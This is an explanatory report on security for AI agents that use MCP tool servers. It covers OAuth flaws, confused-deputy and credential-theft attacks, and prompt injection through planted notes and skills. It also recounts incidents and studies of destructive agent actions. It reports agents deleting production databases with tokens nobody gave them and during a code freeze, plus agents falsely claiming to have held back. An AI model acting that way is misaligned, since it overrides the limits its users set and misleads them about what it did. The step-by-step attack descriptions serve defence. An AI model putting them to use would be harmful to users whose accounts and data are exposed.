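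Because a broker keeps the secret from the agent, people may claim that the agent is safe. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. Code that the agent runs in a sandbox gets only the name of a connector, a stored record that links a credential to one service. When the code sends a request to that service, the vault adds the credential.

Two experiments took place on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The experiments consisted of 16 checks, each with an expected result written down beforehand. Some checks searched for the credential in environment variables and in files where programs commonly keep keys. Others sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached the credential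 to a request for the wrong destination.

A sandbox with no network connection would pass most of these tests, so the team needed a positive control, a request that had to succeed. Without supplying a credential, the code asked GitHub which user was logged in, and GitHub returned an account. The negative controls were requests that had to go out without the credential. The echo services returned no authorization header, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it lacked authentication. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

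The FRED connector, however, did not work. It was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues recorded this as a functional failure, not a security failure, since nothing leaked. This weakens the FRED half of the study, because a connector that never logged in is a poor test of whether a working one would leak. The GitHub half has both kinds of control and provides most of the study's evidence.

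The product's makers ran sixteen probes, which show that the vault can do what they describe but not that it resists a determined attacker. They did not test prompt injection attacks, destinations that an attacker controls, or redirects, which might carry a credential to another site.

Kenney and colleagues estimated how much the vault helps against eight threats. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings, so the scores below are judgements, not measurements.

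| Threat | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The vault reduces the risk of credential theft most and the risk of credential misuse least. The score for a connector with too many permissions falls by only a quarter, because a key that can delete data can still do so when the vault sends it. The score for prompt injection falls by about half but remains the second highest, since an attacker who can steer the agent, for example with a planted note, does not need the key itself.

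## Whose authority a tool call uses

When the repaired notes server deletes a note, it uses its own key, so the notes service that stores the data can't tell who requested the deletion. This hardly matters while the author is the only user. Suppose the author puts the server online at `https://notes.example.com/mcp`, and other people connect to it, each with their own notes. OAuth, the standard behind the sign-ins described above, lets the server tell these callers apart and limit what each may do.

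### Roles, audience and scope

OAuth has four roles. The user is the resource owner, the person the notes belong to. The host is the client, the application that acts for the user. The notes server is the resource server, which accepts tokens and limits access to what each token allows. The authorization server signs the user in and issues the tokens.

Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol, the tool server directs the host to a login service. The host first sends a request without a token. The notes server refuses it and points to a small file that names an authorization server. The host reads the file, fetches the authorization server's description of itself and obtains a client ID, which identifies the host to that server. It then opens the user's browser for the sign-in. A malicious tool server can abuse its control over which login service the host uses.

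A token's audience is the service it was issued for. The host must put the notes server's web address in a parameter called `resource`, both when it starts the sign-in and when it collects the token. The notes server must refuse any token meant for a different service. Without this check, the operator of a calendar server could use the tokens its users send to read their notes. The protection depends partly on the authorization server, which may not support the parameter, but hosts must send it even then.

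The scope of a token is the set of operations it permits. The notes server might define `notes:read` for searching and `notes:delete` for deleting. If a host with a read-only token calls `delete_note`, the server should refuse and name the scope that the call needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="notes:delete",
                         error_description="Deleting notes needs more permission"
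```

The host can then send the user back to the authorization server to approve a broader token, which the specification calls step-up authorization.

Audience and scope restrict the token that the host sends to the notes server, but not the key that the notes server sends to the notes service. A `notes:read` token prevents a deletion only if the notes server's code checks the scope before it uses the key.

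### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards that token to another service. The notes author could do this by asking each user for their existing token for the notes service. This is appealing because the server needs no key of its own and the notes service applies each user's permissions.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards a client's token to another service. Suppose a notes server forwards tokens this way to a notes service. The server may be unable to read a token that another company issued, and so can't tell its callers apart. The service's logs may show the calls as coming from someone other than the notes server, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token can use the notes server to take data out. Rate limits and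 other controls that depend on a token's audience may also stop working.

Instead, the notes server should get its own token for the notes service through a separate sign-in. Each user can still have their own token, so permissions remain specific to the user.

A server can also check a token's audience correctly and still pass the token through. For example, the notes server might receive a token issued for itself and forward it to the notes service. The service should reject the token because it was issued for another program. A service that accepts it is evidently not checking audiences, so it may also accept tokens stolen from elsewhere.

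### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. MCP's maintainers apply the term mainly to an attack on proxy servers. A proxy server connects many hosts to another company's service but logs in to that service as a single OAuth client. The notes server becomes a proxy server if it sends each user to the notes service to sign in and always identifies itself there as `notes-proxy`.

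The attack requires four conditions at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorization server.
- The proxy lets hosts register themselves automatically, and each gets its own client ID.
- The other company's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, and doesn't ask again while the cookie is there.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each host before sending them on to that authorization server.

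On the notes server, the attack would proceed as follows:

1. The user connects an ordinary host and signs in to the notes service through the notes server.
2. The notes service sets a cookie recording that the user has approved `notes-proxy`.
3. The attacker registers a host with the notes server, gives their own website as its return address, and sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for that host.
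4. The user clicks the link, and the browser sends the cookie along with the request.
5. The notes service recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen.
6. The notes service returns a code to the notes server, which sends the browser on to the attacker's website with a code of its own.
7. The attacker exchanges this second code for an access token.
8. The attacker calls the notes server's tools as the user.

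An audience check would not stop this attack because the attacker's token is real, issued for the notes server and attached to the user's account. The flaw is that the user approved a different host, and the notes service could not distinguish the two hosts because both reached it as `notes-proxy`.

To fix this, the proxy must ask for the user's consent itself before sending them to the other company. The consent page must name the host, list the permissions requested and show the return address that will receive the code. The proxy must record which hosts each user has approved. It must also reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one, and prevent other websites from embedding the consent page, because an embedding site could trick the user into clicking "approve".

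Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports remote MCP servers that shared one client ID and handled consent badly, so that one click on a link could give an attacker the victim's account. Obsidian reported the flaws to the vendors in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. In October, GitLab's advisory database listed a similar flaw in FastMCP, a framework for writing MCP servers. According to Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx*, the fix added a page that shows the host's name and return address and asks the user to approve or deny the host.

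Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes a second FastMCP flaw that a consent page did not prevent, in servers that use GitHub for sign-in. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications that a user has already authorized. An attacker could start a sign-in with their own host, approve it on the FastMCP page and copy the GitHub address that came next. If a victim who had already authorized the application opened that address, GitHub would not ask for consent, and FastMCP did not properly check the consent when the victim returned. To prevent this, the maintainers require a proxy to set a random, single-use value in the browser after the user approves, and to check for it when the browser returns.

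### Ambient authority

A program has ambient authority when it acts with all of its account's permissions, regardless of what the task needs or who asked for it. A local server has the authority of the user who started it. A remote server that holds one unrestricted key has the authority of that key, even if its tools are meant to do much less.

Authority can also come from a program's position on a network. A host that runs on a company's own machines can often reach internal addresses that outsiders cannot. During the sign-in, a malicious tool server can tell the host to fetch login details from one of these addresses, and the host will do so. Cloud providers use one such address to give credentials to the machines they run. The maintainers advise hosts to refuse private addresses and to apply the same checks to redirects.

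| Failure | Authority used | Would an audience check stop it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token passthrough | The caller's token for another service | Yes, at the first server that checks | A separate token for each service |
| Confused deputy (proxy) | The user's approval of a different host | No | Consent for each host |
| Ambient authority | Everything the server's account may do | No | A narrower account, key or sandbox |

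The flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which let a planted instruction make `git_add` and `git_diff_staged` return the user's SSH key, is harder to classify. The server was a confused deputy in the general sense, because an outsider who could not read the key got the server to read it. Per-host consent would not have prevented this, since the user had approved both the host and the server. The server could read the key because it ran with all of the user's permissions, and a sandbox would have blocked that access.

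### The dispute over local servers

The command that starts a local server runs with the authority of the account that runs the host. On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published a report calling this a systemic vulnerability in MCP's official development kits.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* describes how OX found the flaw. GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, let users configure their own local server by supplying a command and its arguments. OX found that any operating-system command entered there would run, even if it did not start a server, and that the user got an error message only after the command had run. OX traced the behaviour to the official kits. OX says it executed commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers, made more than 30 disclosures and obtained 10 vulnerability listings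 rated critical or high.

Anthropic answered that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software connected GPT Researcher to MCP, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, and left developers responsible for securing the code.

According to 三木 (2026), in *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否*, an article for the Japanese site @IT, OX proposed that the kits run only commands declared in a manifest, or only those on an approved list. Either change would protect every project built on the kits. Anthropic refused, saying that the existing design was a safe default and that developers should sanitise the input. When the article appeared, 三木 had found no other experts making OX's criticism.

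OX and Anthropic are partly describing different situations. OX's examples include the coding applications Cursor and Windsurf, which run on the user's own machine. A user who approves a command there risks their own files, so Anthropic's answer is reasonable as long as the application shows the command clearly. On a shared web service, a customer types the command, but it runs on the company's machine. The customer's permission doesn't protect the company, because the customer may be the attacker.

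OX's remedy is also limited because many local servers start through general-purpose programs such as `python` or `npx`, which downloads and runs a package. A list that allows `npx` allows any published package unless it also restricts the arguments. A service that lets customers add servers needs to choose the commands itself or run each one in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable.

The maintainers require a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the whole command, including its arguments, and wait for the user's approval. They also recommend that the host highlight dangerous patterns such as `sudo` or `rm -rf` and start the server with restricted access to files and the network.

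Press reports differ on the scale of the problem. 三木 reports more than 7,000 affected servers and 150 million downloads, while TechRadar's *Experts flag potentially critical security issues at heart of Anthropic MCP* reports over 200,000 exposed instances. A download count includes many programs that never let an outsider choose a command, so it is a poor measure of how many are open to attack.

### How the authorization rules changed

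Each revision has made the rules for remote servers stricter, usually by requiring hosts and servers to check something they had previously assumed.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) based authorization on OAuth 2.1. Its worked example assumed the tool server was also the authorization server, although the protocol allowed them to be separate. A developer who followed the example had to build a login system as well as the tools.

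Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol treated the tool server as a resource server, so an existing login service could issue the tokens. The revision also made the `resource` parameter mandatory, which ties a token to one server, according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*. The accompanying guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), stated that the specification forbade token passthrough. Authorization remained optional in the Model Context Protocol (2025), and the rules still did not cover local servers.

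The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a new way for hosts to identify themselves. With automatic registration, any program could request a client ID from an authorization server under any name. Under the new method, the client ID is a web address where the host's maker publishes a description of the host, so an impostor can't use the name without controlling the address. The method is weaker for applications on a user's own machine. These usually receive the sign-in code at a `localhost` address (one on the same computer), so the description can't prove which program is listening there. The same revision let hosts request scopes in stages.

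The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration and addressed the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tries to make the host send them a code issued by an honest one. A host may connect to dozens of tool servers and so use many authorization servers. An authorization server should now include its own identifier, called `iss`, in its response. The host must compare any `iss` it receives with the identifier it recorded before the sign-in, and refuse to continue if they differ. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this class of attack as more common in MCP because a single client talks to many servers.

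Model Context Protocol also forbade hosts to use credentials issued by one authorization server with another. Removing sessions closed off another problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) records that the official Python SDK had accepted requests for an existing session from anyone who knew its identifier, without checking that the sender had created it.

Under this revision's mix-up rule, authorization servers are only encouraged to send `iss`, and the host proceeds without the check if a server neither sends it nor advertises support for it. The maintainers expect to make `iss` compulsory in a future revision. Dissanayaka (2026) therefore overstates the rule in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* by calling the revision's fixes "non-negotiable requirements". Tigera lists several problems that the revision leaves open, including how to identify an agent, authorize each request separately and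 record a chain of delegation.

### The flaw in the official Python kit

In September 2026 the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK disclosed a flaw that let a malicious tool server steal a host's login credentials. According to *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026), the advisory covers versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The security firm Cycode reported the flaw and demonstrated the full theft in a test.

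The attack exploited the step in which the tool server tells the host where to log in. A malicious server could name the attacker's own login service. It could also name the user's real service but give the attacker's address for collecting tokens. In the second case the user saw the genuine login page, so had no reason to be suspicious. The kit then sent the attacker the authorization code and the one-time secret without which a stolen code is normally useless. It also sent the client secret, a long-lived password with which the host identifies itself. The attacker could use these to get a token from the real service with every permission the user had granted the host.

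The `iss` check does not reliably prevent this. An attacker can supply details that name the real service, and if the host takes the expected identifier from those details, the real service's response will match. According to the specification, the check offers no protection when the expected identifier comes from an unvalidated source. Programs that log in on their own behalf, with no user present, are more exposed because they have no browser response to check. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale for these programs and 6.5 for hosts where a person has to sign in.

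Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 work out which login service to expect before fetching any details, and reject details that name a different one. For two of the kit's components, which serve programs that run without a user, the upgrade has no effect until the developer also names the login service in the code. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers also have to clear stored registrations, and anyone who may have connected to an untrusted server should replace the client secret and revoke its tokens.

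The second variant was public well before the fix. By March 2026, Billieres (2026) had described an attack on both the Python and TypeScript kits, in which a server shows a real login page but collects the code at another address, and wrote that no patch existed. Relying on the specification alone is risky, because hosts built on an official kit skipped a check that their users would have assumed was there. For programs without a user, the only sound fix is to get the login service's identity from somewhere other than the tool server.

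### Between the server and its back end

The authorization rules don't cover the connection from a tool server to the database or other service behind it. The internet security company Akamai used a partly AI-based automated tool to examine this connection in about 300 official MCP servers, and published vulnerabilities in three.

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data. Its MCP server checked each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and inspected queries before running them. However, it did not inspect the `db_name` argument, which should contain only a database name. The server placed this text in front of the query, so a caller could put database commands in it. The inspection covered only the first part of the combined text. Anyone with access to a connected host could run arbitrary commands on the database, whatever their clearance.

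The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, had no authentication when it ran over HTTP and accepted connections from any network that could reach it. It checked only that queries began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. A stranger could therefore query any table, and Akamai says this could lead to a full takeover of the database. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree, which makes the server, added OAuth as an option two weeks after Akamai contacted it but left the weak query check in the code.

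The third flaw was in a server for Alibaba's managed database service. Anyone who could reach the server could search an index of table structures without logging in. The index may contain table names and other details useful for planning an attack. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw, and Akamai referred it to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

Akamai considers the three representative of a broader problem, but its article doesn't report how many of the 300 servers it judged sound, so it doesn't support a failure rate. In the Doris case, the attack would have worked even if OAuth had identified the caller perfectly, because the server's database connection had more authority than the caller. If the server had used an account that could only read the permitted tables, the database would have refused the injected commands that the server's own check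 missed.

### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. On the notes server, this applies to the tokens that hosts send and to the keys that the server uses:

| Tool | Scope the host's token needs | Key the server uses |
|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | `notes:read` | A key that can only read |
| `delete_note` | `notes:delete` | A key that can delete single notes |
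| `reset_workspace` | None available to agents | None; the author runs it from a separate program |

The separate keys limit the damage from a mistake in the server's code. If `search_notes` has a flaw like the one in Doris, the notes service will reject the deletion because the key doesn't permit it. This works only if the service issues restricted keys, and not all do.

The scopes limit what each host can ask for. The maintainers recommend starting with a small set that covers low-risk reading and requesting more when a tool needs it. A careless server author can defeat this by not saying which scopes to request in the server's first refusal, because the host then requests every scope that the server advertises. If those include `notes:delete`, the host asks for deletion rights at the first sign-in, before the user has asked to delete anything.

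Step-up authorization can leave a host with delete access after the user has approved only one deletion. When a host requests an additional scope, it should also request the scopes it already has so that it doesn't lose them. The resulting token can both read and delete until it expires, and a refresh token may extend that access. A planted instruction that arrives while the access lasts can lead the agent to use it.

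Keeping write access away from the agent avoids this. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's setup for automated workflows, in which the MCP server can only read. The agent can propose changes but has no token to make them, and a separate job with its own permissions carries them out. A gateway also holds a list of the tools that an agent may see.

A server may also vary its tool list according to the caller's token. A host whose token grants only `notes:read` would then receive the definition of `search_notes` but not `delete_note`. The model can't choose a tool that isn't in its list, and the shorter list takes up less of its context. The list must depend on the token sent with each request, since the Model Context Protocol forbids servers to vary it by connection or in response to earlier calls.

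A tool list filtered by the caller's scope should carry the `private` cache label, or a shared gateway could serve an administrator's list to other callers. A caller who knows or guesses the name of a hidden tool, such as `delete_note`, can still send a `tools/call` request for it, so the server has to check the scope again when the call arrives.

A server can help an attacker even when it correctly refuses a call. Suppose that during a search the model reads a planted note telling it to delete everything, and the host has only a read token. The server rejects the deletion call and names the missing scope, and the host may then ask the user to approve that scope. If the user agrees without asking why a search needs deletion rights, the host repeats the call with a token that permits it.

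## What makes a tool destructive

To put `delete_note` behind its own scope, the notes server's developer has to decide that it is more dangerous than `search_notes`. That decision is easy, but other tools are harder to classify, partly because two definitions of "destructive" are in use.

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. A tool that only adds things, such as new notes, is additive, while `delete_note` is destructive. The distinction doesn't apply to tools that change nothing, such as `search_notes`.

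*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how servers and hosts obtain approval for dangerous calls, defines destructive tools more broadly than the protocol does. Its coders mark a tool as destructive if a call can delete, overwrite, send or publish something, move money, stop a running program or execute arbitrary commands. These effects all reach outside the conversation and are hard to undo, whereas the protocol's distinction depends on whether anything is lost.

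A destructive tool is best understood as one with at least one possible call that irreversibly deletes or overwrites data, sends messages, moves money or runs arbitrary commands, even if nearly all calls to it are harmless. This definition fits the harm better than one limited to data loss. For example, someone whose agent has emailed a salary list to the wrong address has lost no data but is still in trouble.

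### Applying the definitions

| Tool | Under the protocol's contrast | In the wider sense |
|---|---|---|
| A delete that moves notes to a recycle bin | Destructive | Destructive only if nobody can restore the notes |
| A reset of all settings to their defaults | Destructive | Destructive, unless the server keeps the old settings |
| `write_file`, which creates or replaces a file | Destructive | Destructive |
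| `send_email` | Additive | Destructive |
| `create_database` on a paid service | Additive | Arguable, because it spends money |
| `delete_note`, which is safe to repeat | Destructive | Destructive |
| `execute_sql` | Destructive | Destructive |

A recycle bin makes an agent's deletions safe only if it covers the method the agent uses. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, used to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume (a storage disk) if they had deleted it in the web dashboard. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the return of a volume that had disappeared on 13 April 2026. An employee replied that deletions through the API, which programs use, were immediate and permanent. A bin is also little help if the agent has another tool that empties it.

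A reset to defaults overwrites every setting that someone has changed, and the user may not remember the old values. It may sound mild because it deletes no records.

`write_file` is destructive only when a file already exists at the path; otherwise it creates a new one. A tool author can remove this ambiguity by offering two tools, one of which refuses to change an existing file. Railway's command-line program makes a similar split, with a separate `--overwrite` option that replaces an existing file.

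Additive tools can do lasting damage too. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that set up a database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for 35 MB of data and chose an enterprise plan at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when about $30 would have been enough. Deleting the database would not recover that money.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Deleting note `n-17` is idempotent because the second call finds no note to delete. This lets a host retry the call after a lost connection without deleting anything else, but the first call still destroys the note. `reset_workspace` is idempotent only if nothing changes between calls. If the user writes new notes after the first reset, the second reset erases those too.

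`execute_sql` runs whatever database command the model writes. It can count the rows in a table or drop the table, so whether a call is destructive depends on its arguments. Both definitions correctly mark the tool as destructive, but this doesn't distinguish reads from deletions, and a host that judges calls by tool alone must treat both the same way. A command line is even more general, since an agent can use it to call any service for which it finds a credential.

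### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, published while the data still seemed to be lost. Railway, which hosted PocketOS, gave its own version a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

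The agent ran in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

It needed a Railway token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know that it also worked for the rest of Railway's API, including the `volumeDelete` operation.

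The agent deleted the volume that held the production data in a single command. It used `curl`, a command-line program that sends web requests, to send Railway the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried out the request at once, as it would have for any program with a valid token. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterwards in response to a question, though many news reports treated it as a confession. In the same reply, the agent quoted one of the rules it was working under, which prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that records versions of code, unless the user asked for them. As worded, the rule applied to git, but the agent had called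 a hosting company's API.

Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

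More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes this as a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote in a post that customers were running again on the old backup by then.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. The API call had also deleted the records of the customer's own backups, which made those backups look unavailable.

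Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Crane considered Railway's failures worse, because its API required no confirmation, its backups were deleted along with the data, and its tokens had no limits. He also argued that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safety layer. Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab called the API route a legacy endpoint, and Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could now also undo API deletions for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that some social media users criticised Crane as well.

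Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, but Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that the token-creation flow had steered Crane to the broadest kind. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens restrict which projects a program can reach, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular kinds of action only for OAuth sign-ins. A token limited to PocketOS's production project, which Crane would have needed to manage its domains, could therefore presumably still have deleted the production volume.

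The agent carried out the deletion by calling Railway's API from the command line, without using any tool server. Railway does run an MCP server, which it had promoted the day before. Abdelwahab recommends that server because it issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects, and says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, since a fixed set can include a delete tool. A carefully limited server also gives little protection if the agent has a command line and can find a broader token on the same disk.

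### Other deletions

The best-known earlier case is from July 2025, when an agent run by Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software, deleted a live database. Al Hasan and Biswas recount that the agent had run unauthorised commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) gives an example, without names, of an agent that deleted a database hosted by Amazon together with its snapshots, the saved copies meant for recovery. The example matches the developer Alexey Grigorev's loss, reported in March 2026. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

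The clearest example of a deletion through a connected database tool is a demonstration staged by the security company Eve Security. Migdal (2026), *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, describes a developer who asks Cursor to carry out a task from Linear, a service for tracking work. The agent loads a small skill that standardises how it closes such tickets. The skill contains an instruction to drop a table of insurance claims, and the agent, which has access to the database, does so. Eve Security sells a product that screens agents' actions. Its article doesn't report how many attempts the demonstration took, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

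### What users of coding agents report

News coverage favors dramatic cases. Al Hasan and Biswas drew a broader sample from the public issue trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code. They collected 16,586 issues and had three language models vote on which described a safety failure. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 of the 789 candidates.

The reviewers could give one incident several labels. They labelled 134 incidents (24.5%) as destructive operations, the second most common label after violated instructions (221 incidents). The study defines a destructive operation as an irreversible command that permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. Unlike the two definitions above, this one describes an event and not a tool, so a deletion that the user asked for doesn't count, even if the tool was the same.

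In one of these incidents, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and replaced them with 555 lines that didn't work. The reviewers rated 150 of the 547 incidents as critical and 176 as high in severity, and recorded data loss in 170.

Destructive operations occurred mostly when users had asked for a bug fix (77) or help with setup and configuration (65). These add up to more than the 134 incidents, so some must count under both. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend stricter limits for such tasks, which is sensible because the tasks require permission to change files. But the counts don't show that these tasks are riskier than others, since people may use coding agents for them more often.

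The 24.5% is a share of reported failures, not of all agent sessions, because the study has no count of sessions that went well. People are also more likely to report a deleted project than a minor annoyance. The reports come mainly from a few popular tools, and the study doesn't separate actions through tool servers from those through an agent's built-in commands. The study is still good evidence that users regularly complain about deletions they didn't request.

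### Whether models hold back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents refrain from harmful actions, using 17 models and 42 simulated environments whose tools the agents reached over MCP. Issue trackers can't show this, because people don't report deletions that didn't happen.

The test consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, a user may ask an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

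A program checked the log of tool calls to see whether the agent had taken the critical action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply amounted to a refusal or a question. A model got credit for a pair of tasks only if it handled both correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models were much better at doing a task than at recognising that they shouldn't. On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

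Liu and colleagues also compared 131 pairs that asked the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, with 132 that asked only for information. A cautious model would refuse more readily in the first group. On the tasks where agents should have held back, the judge classed 63.0% of replies as refusals in the first group and 62.0% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

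This is a loose test of irreversible actions, because "changing something" also covers harmless steps such as creating a record. The category for high-stakes actions is more relevant, and paired scores in it ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the balance in the simulated bank was too low.

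Some agents acted first and noticed the problem later. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions conflicted. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have held back), the agent claimed in its final reply to have held back when it had already acted or delivered what it should have withheld. A user who read only the reply would believe that nothing had happened. Looking for the problem beforehand might not be enough either. Among failures in tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, 74% came after a tool result had already shown the sign to the model.

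Each model attempted each task only once, and language models wrote the tasks, although human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may or may not score higher. Recent Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than their predecessors, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining.

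### Three causes

A destructive call can result from a model error, a planted instruction or poor tool design, and each needs a different remedy.

A model error is a wrong tool call that the model makes without anyone trying to mislead it. Examples include the PocketOS agent's assumption about staging and cancelling a flight before checking for a replacement. Better models should make fewer such errors, although the AgentAbstain results suggest that greater skill at tasks doesn't by itself bring more restraint.

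The model may carry out a planted instruction, such as the one in Eve Security's skill, exactly as written. Migdal objects to treating the demonstration as only a bad prompt, because the agent trusted the skill as much as the developer's request and already had the access it needed. To prevent this, a team would have to review skills and connectors as it reviews other code, or keep database access away from agents that read outside text.

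A poorly designed tool destroys more than a careful caller would expect, or steers callers towards the destructive option. Prisma makes software for defining and changing databases. Madden, who leads the engineering team there, writes that older versions suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, whenever the database reached a state they couldn't handle. When a safety warning blocked an unattended run, the error message named the option that would override the warning. In one case, an agent that was supposed to add a field followed such a message and dropped 87 tables, because the settings file pointed at the production database.

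Prisma's "shadow database" is an even less obvious danger. It is a scratch copy that classic Prisma erases without asking each time it plans a change. If a developer enters a real database's address in the shadow database setting, Prisma will erase that database's contents. Madden connects this to a developer whose production tables were empty ten minutes into an agent session in July 2026, but doesn't establish that the setting caused the loss.

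A model error or planted instructions can lead an agent to make a harmful call, but the tool's design mostly determines how much damage the call does. The PocketOS incident had both kinds of cause, because the agent should not have tried to delete a volume and Railway's API should not have made the deletion permanent immediately.

It is unknown how often each cause is responsible. Al Hasan and Biswas studied only failures without an attacker, so their figures exclude failures caused by planted instructions. They also examined 15 incidents and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it. They call this result preliminary, and 15 cases are too few to support a percentage.

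### Are these failures of the tools?

Madden argues that catastrophic deletions are tool failures and "aren't really agent failures." Database designers have long expected users to know what they are doing and blamed them for any loss. Beginners made the same mistakes before agents existed, and agents only make them faster. Madden recommends removing the dangerous commands, since an agent trying to finish a task will override a warning if it can.

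The evidence supports part of this. Railway's support thread shows that a customer could lose a volume through the same API eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, so any program that called the API carried that risk. Fixing the tool also works whatever the cause, because an API that can reverse a deletion protects against both a confused model and an attacker, while a better model reduces only its own errors.

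The argument is weaker as an account of who or what was at fault. The PocketOS agent searched for a token nobody had given it and used it for something nobody had requested. Railway could limit the damage from that behaviour but did not cause it. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway had to change its API, but also points out that a person would usually know the difference between staging and production. Many of the 134 destructive operations were deletions of code and files on users' own machines, where a coding agent needs to be able to delete things to work. Better tool design also cannot undo an email once the recipient has read it.

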